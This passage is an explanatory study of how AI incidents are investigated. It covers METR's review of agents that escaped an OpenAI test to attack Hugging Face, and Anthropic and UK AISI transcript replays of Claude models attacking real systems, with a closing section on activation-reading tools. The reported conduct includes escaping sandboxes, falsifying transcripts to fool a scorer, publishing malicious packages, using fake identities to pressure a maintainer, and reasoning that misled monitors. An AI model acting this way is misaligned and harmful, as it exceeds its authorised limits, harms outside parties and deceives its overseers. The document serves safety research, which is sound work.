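If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance, the investigator needs

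$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

This formula gives the earlier figure of about 30,000 runs for a one-in-10,000 output. An investigator who stops after 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the output, and one who stops after 10,000 still has a 37 per cent chance. By the same formula, if 100 reruns are all harmless, the true rate of harmful outputs could still be as high as 3 per cent.

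Finding a cause takes far more runs than seeing the behaviour once, because the investigator has to compare two rates. Suppose that deleting a sentence from the prompt would halve the rate, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The investigator would need roughly 470,000 runs of each version of the prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is feasible for a short chatbot reply, but for an agent's task of two million tokens, even 30,000 full reruns would take 60 billion tokens. Resampling from a saved point just before the behaviour takes much less compute, but it measures only the probability of the behaviour from that point on, not how likely the agent was to get there.

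### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents have to break into a program using one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a board they improvised on a shared internal server. Some got onto the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack reached parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in it ran on an unreleased research model. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual safeguards.

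Two reports followed on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Few outside investigators of an AI incident have had as much material as they did. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

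METR received the transcripts in stages. OpenAI first supplied about 80, then about 200 more picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a sample of messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For METR's third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board. METR then sampled 100 messages, traced 93 of them to the exact actions that posted them, and identified the likely author of six more. METR did not learn until this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

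METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, that an agent had arranged for the recorded command or result to differ from the real one. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. In their chains of thought, the agents linked their interest in tampering to an automated scorer that they expected to read the transcripts, but OpenAI had not set up a scorer to read them.

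OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that METR saw the false results in transcripts OpenAI had supplied, and neither report resolves the discrepancy. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different log, or perhaps OpenAI meant changes to a record after the fact, which METR looked for and did not find.

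The tampering is less of a problem for studying the model than for reconstructing the attack. According to METR, the technique did not let agents see any output that was missing from the transcript. A falsified transcript therefore still recorded the model's context accurately, even though it was wrong about what had happened on the machine. Missing text is a bigger problem for recomputing activations, and most of the transcripts had small gaps. The machines the agents worked on were sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the record and returned the agent to an earlier state. In its chain of thought, one agent mentions messages on the board that it had evidently posted but had no record of posting. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

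Because of the volume of text, METR delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that METR took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

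#### The model nobody could run

METR could not run the research model that drove the attack, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". According to its technical report, OpenAI moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. The weights still existed, but nobody could use them to explain the incident during METR's investigation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, saw no good reason to lock out OpenAI's own researchers permanently. Restricting access at first was reasonable after the attack, but researchers could study the model on a machine with no connection to anything else. OpenAI doesn't explain in its report whether it considered this.

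Neither report describes examining the models' internals. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of training and evaluation runs, all of which are text the models produced. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched both reports for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He attributes the lack of internal examination only partly to choice, citing Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models on long agentic tasks.

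The text alone did give a good explanation of how so many agents came to be on the message board. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Agents with an impossible task kept looking for other ways to pass, and some found the board. This is strong evidence of a tendency, although the unsolved tasks may have differed from the rest in other ways.

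It is much less clear why particular agents joined the attack. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon took part. At least one agent described the activity as malicious in its chain of thought and stayed out. To explain the difference, researchers would need access to the model. They could then take an agent that joined and one that stayed out, rerun the model many times from the point where each came across the attack, and swap parts of the two contexts. That would show whether something in the second agent's context made it more likely to refuse, or whether the difference was due to chance in sampling.

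METR's evidence about motives comes from an AI classifier that sorted the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Even if the labels are right, they only describe what the agents wrote before acting. The agents might still have acted without any hope of learning about the scorer.

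The terms of the investigation limited it further. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it allowed METR to print only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. In another comment on LessWrong, someone argued that a report produced under such conditions can't be called independent. METR stated that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. The lack of a model to run seems a bigger obstacle to explaining the agents' behaviour than the redactions.

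According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would want a full investigation to include running every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. It would also like ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model differs. In this case METR got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. OpenAI used its own training records to study how the behaviour developed, but outsiders could not check the results.

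### What each level of access can support

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process model for AI forensics, published in August 2026, sets out what an investigator can collect, preserve, analyse and report at each level of access.

| Access | Typical investigator | Evidence | Methods | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The developer | Weights, training data, all logs | Tracing outputs to training data, comparing weights, probing activations | A causal account that others with the same access can reproduce |
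| Grey-box | A company that deploys another firm's model | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents, records of tool use | Matching up logs, replaying the parts it controls | A partial reconstruction with probable causes |
| Black-box | A regulator or outside response team | Inputs, outputs, timing | Testing behaviour, building a surrogate | A description of the behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

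They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer of the underlying model traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in its training data. The firm can't see those examples, but its logs show that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The regulator can demonstrate the harmful pattern in a surrogate but can't tell whether the cause lies in the model or its inputs. By then, the developer has also updated the model.

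Dehghantanha and Homayoun also note that the developer usually holds the longest-lasting evidence, such as weights and training data, while the people who first notice the harm depend on logs that may never have existed. They rank activations as the most perishable evidence and call recovering them "largely aspirational". This is too pessimistic for language models, because anyone with the weights and the full context can recompute the activations. Saving the context should therefore come first.

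Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their scheme on a set of real investigations. The Hugging Face case suggests that the scheme should treat access as a limit on what investigators can conclude, and allow for them stopping well short of it. OpenAI owned the weights and so had white-box access in principle, but everything in its report comes from the models' text and from system logs. The scheme should also place somewhat less confidence in white-box findings, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing outputs to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce.

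### Which barriers are choices

Developers could remove many of these obstacles. They can keep the weights of every model they test, log the full context with each compaction marked, and record the model version and sampling settings with every output. They can also run tests on deterministic serving software, since a 34 per cent overhead is easier to accept in a test than in a product with millions of users. And they can let outsiders run a locked model under supervision. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and their providers to keep the logs, but an unreleased model in an internal test may not count as such a system.

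Even under the best policy, chance and the outside world would remain barriers. Investigators can replay an agent's transcript up to a certain point, but after that something has to respond to its next command. Nobody can rerun the agents on the real Hugging Face, and a simulated copy will differ from it in ways that could change the agents' behaviour. Storing all activations is also impractical, but it is unnecessary because investigators can recompute them from the weights and the context. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 126 layers and a state of 16,384 numbers per token after each one. At two bytes per number, that is about 4 megabytes per token, roughly a million times the size of the text.

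Keeping everything would also do harm. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a company that stores every conversation in case of a rare incident exposes all of them to theft and legal demands. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the most useful evidence may contain personal data or trade secrets. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary chats on a schedule but preserve any chat once someone reports a problem with it. The case for full logging is much stronger in evaluations, where there is usually no customer privacy to protect.

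Test records are also a security risk. The message board in the Hugging Face incident held working credentials and attack methods, so a complete copy of the evidence is also useful to a criminal. Leaving evidence in place can be just as dangerous. OpenAI reported that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access using material that the earlier agents had left on the shared server. Investigators need such material preserved on a system that no agent can reach.

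## Replaying transcripts of the 2026 Claude incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in their chains of thought. Anthropic inferred that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to operational failures. On 9 September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic retracted this account. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

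The model's chain of thought also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. When the company tested the monitor on the worst of the incidents, it flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions with the chain of thought included and about 50 per cent with it removed.

If the July explanation is right and the models attacked only because they thought the targets were fake, stronger evidence that the targets were real should have stopped them. Anyone with the transcript and the model can test this by changing the evidence in the transcript and rerunning the model.

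### What the models did

All four incidents in the September assessment happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. One outside company built all the exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

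Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that test new packages in isolation. One vendor's machine leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

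An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down on schedule. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, reasoned for roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real, and decided it was a replica. The model then broke into an unrelated party's system. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

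In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one it was supposed to attack, because the names were nearly identical. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account. The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped it. After more failed attempts to quit, it entered a third party's machine. Anthropic found this incident late and did not replay it.

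The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

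Unlike Anthropic, AISI had provided internet access on purpose. It reported that an error in some prompts made the task look impossible to solve within its limits, but that the behaviour also occurred in some runs without this error. In August, AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test, a question Anthropic had settled too quickly in July.

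### How a replay works

Anthropic's main experiments follow four steps.

1. The researchers cut the transcript at a decision point, for instance just before the model commits to a harmful plan.
2. They edit what comes before the cut. They may alter the last tool output, insert a message from the user, or write the opening words of the model's next piece of reasoning, which is called a prefill.
3. They resample, letting the model continue many times from the same edited text. If it continues for several turns, another Claude model invents the tool outputs, so no command reaches a real system.
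4. A language model grades each continuation for whether the harmful action occurred.

The researchers do the same with the unedited transcript. The two rates then put limits on the probability that a given factor was necessary.

The choice of decision point matters as much as the edit, because everything before that point stays in the context, including any harmful steps the model has already taken.

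### Evidence that changed what Mythos 5 wrote

The Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions. Anthropic added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details, to the transcript at action 67, where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, and sampled five more turns. The share of continuations acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share that acted outside the sandbox stayed near 45 per cent. At action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, the share acting outside the sandbox was higher, and the added evidence again had no clear effect on it. One continuation said it was "proceeding regardless" after noting that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation.

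These results are hard to reconcile with the July explanation, since the attack was no weaker when the model expressed less confidence in its stated belief. But the model could acknowledge that a target might be real without concluding that it was. Anthropic also tried adding a single line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet. After that, no continuation published the package by the original route, although 22 per cent looked for a simulated way to do it. Evidence that the target was real therefore did change Mythos 5's behaviour, but only when that evidence was unambiguous. Otherwise, the model carried on despite a risk it had itself described, which is reckless in the ordinary sense.

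Reminding the model of the task's limits made it much more likely to stop, but the effect weakened as the model kept working. The researchers inserted a user message saying that only systems explicitly named in the task were in scope. Without this message, the model never stopped. When the message was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays. This fell to 55 per cent when the model had taken one turn since the message, and to 40 per cent after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also saw it in the other two incidents it replayed.

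Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed each tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its chain of thought during the run, Mythos 5 had judged about 1 per cent to be signs of a real system, described 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest.

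This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer the question, whereas the model in the run could ignore it. This explains little of the gap, because the figure is still below 2 per cent if we count only the outputs on which the model in the run took a side. A more important difference is that the copies lacked the prompt, which said there was no internet access. A careful reader who had been told this should need more convincing than one who hadn't. But the model in the run also had hundreds of earlier outputs that were evidence against the prompt's claim, and a careful reader would have considered them together.

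### The research model's unusual decision to stop

Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the point where the model recognised a real company, for up to ten actions at a time. The model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays. In the original transcript it stopped as soon as it recognised the company, which makes it look like the most responsible of the three.

Some of this improbability is to be expected, because Anthropic chose the point where the model had stopped, and a behaviour with a small chance of occurring at many points will look improbable wherever it occurs. Anthropic notes that a low chance at each point may still add up. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions and an 82 per cent chance within 300. If the chances are strongly correlated, it might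 never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

When the researchers replaced the company's name in the replays with a fictitious one, or made other details look clearly fake, the rate of stopping fell from 5.5 per cent to zero. Taking these rates at face value, the real details were certainly necessary for the original stop. But the probability that they were sufficient is only about 0.055, because in most replays the model had the same details and kept going. The explanation that the model stopped because it recognised a real company is therefore true of that one run, but it is a poor guide to what the model would do next time.

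Prefills had much larger effects. The model stopped every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. A neutral opening raised the stopping rate to 14 per cent, so writing the model's first words may itself change the outcome. That effect is too small to explain a jump to 100 per cent, but it is a reason to always include a neutral version.

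Another edit suggests a cause unrelated to beliefs about the internet. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. The break-in would probably not have happened if the original instructions had included this option.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

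Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and never claimed that the site was simulated. It treated the site as part of the exercise because the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. Anthropic therefore expected evidence that the site was real to make no difference, and also tested evidence about permission. The table gives the share of replays in which the model engaged with the real target.

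| Version of the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past access controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula for the probability of necessity gives at least a two-in-three chance that a replay in which the model engaged with the target would have gone differently if the site had carried the notice. For the more serious actions in the middle column, the chance is at least 90 per cent. This is the clearest result in the assessment, because the edits were small, the edit about realism served as a control, and the responses were in the order one would expect if permission was what mattered.

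Opus 4.7 had noticed that the company it attacked was real, but in the replays it considered ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5 per cent of the time. An explanation of the attack should therefore address why the model so rarely considered them. People who ask why it attacked a real company probably assume that it should have noticed the company was real, so an explanation also needs to tell them that it had.

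### Asking the model instead

Anthropic used follow-up questions as a separate method. The researchers cut the transcript short, inserted a human message asking, for example, whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the answer many times. Unlike resampling, which measures what the model does next, this method measures what it says about its situation when someone interrupts.

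Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems. By action 250 about 15 per cent did, and by the time it published the package almost none did, even though evidence that the systems were real had kept growing. After the second compaction, the figure jumped to about 40 per cent. The summary produced by compaction contains no new evidence about the outside world, so the jump suggests that the earlier denials depended heavily on the model's own accumulated text.

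The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question and in 27 per cent when the question was described as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. When it had admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or reduced what it was doing in 7 per cent.

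The internal research model was more forthcoming when confronted with its own reasoning. It conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28 per cent of answers it went on to conclude that the environment was real. Opus 4.7 at first said in 75 per cent of answers that it was authorised. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had none.

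These concessions are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had told the research model that it was explaining away inconvenient results, and a model that tends to agree with its questioner would concede even if the charge were false. The second question to Opus 4.7 nearly states the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that general and pointed questions often got different responses. Differences in responses between versions of a question, such as the effect of the private note, are more informative than any single confession rate.

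### AISI's replays

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used compaction to make their edits. They cut the transcript as Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, had it summarised in the usual way, and added up to 16 statements to the summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In a separate branch, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

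After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the 16 facts, it continued in 3 of 25. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but it is clearly lower than without the prohibition.

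This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Anthropic put its line in the last tool output before an early decision and followed the model for five turns. AISI put its statements in a summary after the model had already prepared the attack. It also followed the model for far longer and counted further preparation as continuing the attack. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, so the distance between the statement and the model's decision could alone account for much of the difference. Nobody seems to have tested the same statement in both positions.

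Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between words and actions in five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap depended partly on the question. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether the attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

They also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In another, a model argued that a fair exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that let the task continue, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as evidence of "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness is suggestive,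 but the maintainer was real, and readers are less likely to judge an argument invalid when its conclusion is true. The comparison between models is better evidence, because Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

#### Agreement, disagreement and outside review

The two organisations agree on the main points. Anthropic had already diagnosed biased reasoning in the September incidents, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe their findings as similar. In its October analysis of the AISI runs, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

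XenoSpectrum reports that Järviniemi and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about why newer Claude models behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested. In their 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. But the two newer models also suspected that they were in a test of alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. In September Anthropic had tentatively attributed the improvement to changes in training. Its own simulated exercises showed a smaller improvement, with severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 and about 30 per cent for each of the two newer models. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an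 identity, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing.

The agreement between the two analyses is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues write that the two groups worked closely together and discussed their findings throughout. Anthropic built the model, and UK AISI ran the test that went wrong.

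METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, is supposed to provide an outside view. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its staff do. METR does not appear to have published a review of either set of incidents by early December. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from that period, covers a different document and relies on that document alone. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of it, but they can't repeat the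 replays unless Anthropic lets them run the same model without its usual safeguards.

### How much weight the replays can bear

Anthropic trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd because Anthropic had just retracted an explanation based on a chain of thought. Resampling has other problems, but it doesn't depend on the model's own account of why it acted, which may be mistaken or dishonest.

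The rates measured in these replays depend a good deal on definitions. In the experiment with realistic evidence, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of unedited replays from action 67. In another experiment from the same action, Anthropic sampled a single turn, and Mythos 5 proceeded about 77 per cent of the time. Both figures may be correct for what they measure, but neither is simply the probability that Mythos 5 would attack. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually err in the same direction in both conditions.

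Language models did much of the grading. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5, one of the models they tested, to write the simulated tool outputs and classify the results. Another difficulty is that because the tools are simulated, a model that says its surroundings are fake is right in a replay, although the models were wrong to say so in the incidents. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it noticed too often that its surroundings were fake.

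AISI also did not replay the incident's exact context. The original summaries called real people "personas" and used the word "sim", and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such language with neutral wording in all their experiments, including those with no further edits. This makes it more striking that Mythos 5 kept attacking. However, they did not measure how much the original wording contributed, although a misleading summary written by the model itself is an obvious possible cause.

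In the only full runs of AISI's actual test for which there is a rate, Mythos 5 took any unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 (21 per cent). That is well below the 60 per cent of runs in the simulated scenarios that included an attempt to deliver malicious code. Those scenarios open with a summary of failed attempts at the task, which probably pushes models towards desperate measures.

Replays answer the question about context, one of the three questions about an incident. They give good evidence that a missing prohibition mattered for Opus 4.7, that the lack of a way to quit mattered for the research model, and that Mythos 5's own recent activity could outweigh an instruction. Replaying a transcript with a different model also gives some information about the weights. At action 67, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of single-turn replays and Opus 5 in all of them. The text was the same,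 so the difference in behaviour came from the weights. This doesn't identify what in training made the weights differ, and Anthropic found no single root cause when it looked. Replays also can't settle whether Mythos 5 in some sense registered that its targets were real while it wrote that they were simulated. That question is about internal states, and Anthropic describes its evidence from activations as inconclusive on its own.

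## Reading a model's activations after an incident

Anthropic applied two tools to Mythos 5's activations to look for doubts that the model never wrote down. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The template lens (T-lens) scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come just before a given word. Both tools only read the activations, so neither can show that the model's behaviour depended on what they find.

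### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) built from two copies of the model being studied. One copy becomes the verbaliser, which describes an activation in words. The other becomes the reconstructor, which estimates the activation from that description alone.

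1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation $h$ at one token, in a middle-to-late layer.
2. They insert $h$ into the verbaliser's prompt, at a spot where the vector for a word would normally go. The prompt asks for a description, and the verbaliser samples a text $z$.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, processes $z$ and outputs a vector $R(z)$.
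4. The training software adjusts the weights of both copies to reduce the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns from examples, with the description as the input and the true activation as the target. The verbaliser's output is sampled text, and there is no correct text to compare it with, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. Each description gets a reward of $-\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

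Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A fresh copy of the model has never processed an inner activation in place of a word, so it outputs nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore trained both copies on example answers before starting reinforcement learning. To get these answers, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet ends. This initial training was enough for a score of 0.3 to 0.4. An NLA's text resembles a report of a model's thoughts partly because Claude wrote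 the first examples in that form.

### Why the descriptions can be false

The reward depends only on whether $R(z)$ is close to $h$. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that this is because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. But the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they can develop a private code. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "cheese" for activations about rabbits, and the reconstructor learned to turn "cheese" back into those activations. The reward would be just as high as if the verbaliser had written "rabbits".

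A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can explain much of the variance in a model's activations even when most of its claims are implausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One began training on Claude's normal answers, and the other on answers that Claude had made false on purpose. After training, the first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second explained 68 per cent, but 99.3 per cent of the second NLA's claims were still implausible given the text that Qwen had processed. Even for the first NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

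The most likely reason is that a description usually ends with a paragraph about the last token, which contains most of what the reconstructor needs. When the experimenters kept only the last paragraph of Claude's answers, the resulting NLA still explained 67 per cent of the variance. The rest of a description can therefore be wrong without reducing the reward much.

Training did remove some kinds of useless text. In another experiment, Claude ended every answer with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbaliser learned to do the same. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning, because it never varied and so used up limited space without giving the reconstructor any information. There is no reason for training to remove a false claim that varies with the activation, since that claim does carry information.

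These results come from a small model and a small dataset, and the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. The post reports that 64 per cent of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 per cent for named people and things and 24 per cent for details. A reader can check these claims against the text, but nobody knows the error rate for claims about what a model suspects or intends, which are the ones that matter for an incident.

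### How the developers tested it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but it doesn't rule out consistent falsehoods, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased, moved or translated.

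They also found that the NLA's claims about the theme of a text are more reliable than its claims about details. Given a passage about Korean history, for example, the NLA got the country and period right but cited a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

In their strongest tests, the researchers altered the model's activations. They gave Opus 4.6 a couplet to complete whose first line ends with "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference, $R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$, to the model's activation at that point. When the change was strong enough, the second line stopped ending in "rabbit" and most often ended in "mouse" or "house". This worked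 only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

A more telling test used a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user who asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and again added the difference to the model's activation. This made odd answers more common, and had a larger effect than a random change. Unlike the mouse edit, this one did not insert the answer the researchers hoped for, so the description probably captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not recur when they tried it through Anthropic's public interface.

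One of their cases is close to an incident-level explanation. A user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, which could look like a lie about what the tool had returned. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. The researchers checked the main part of this explanation with an independent method, attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output. The graphs supported it, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92.

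#### Unspoken suspicion of being in a test

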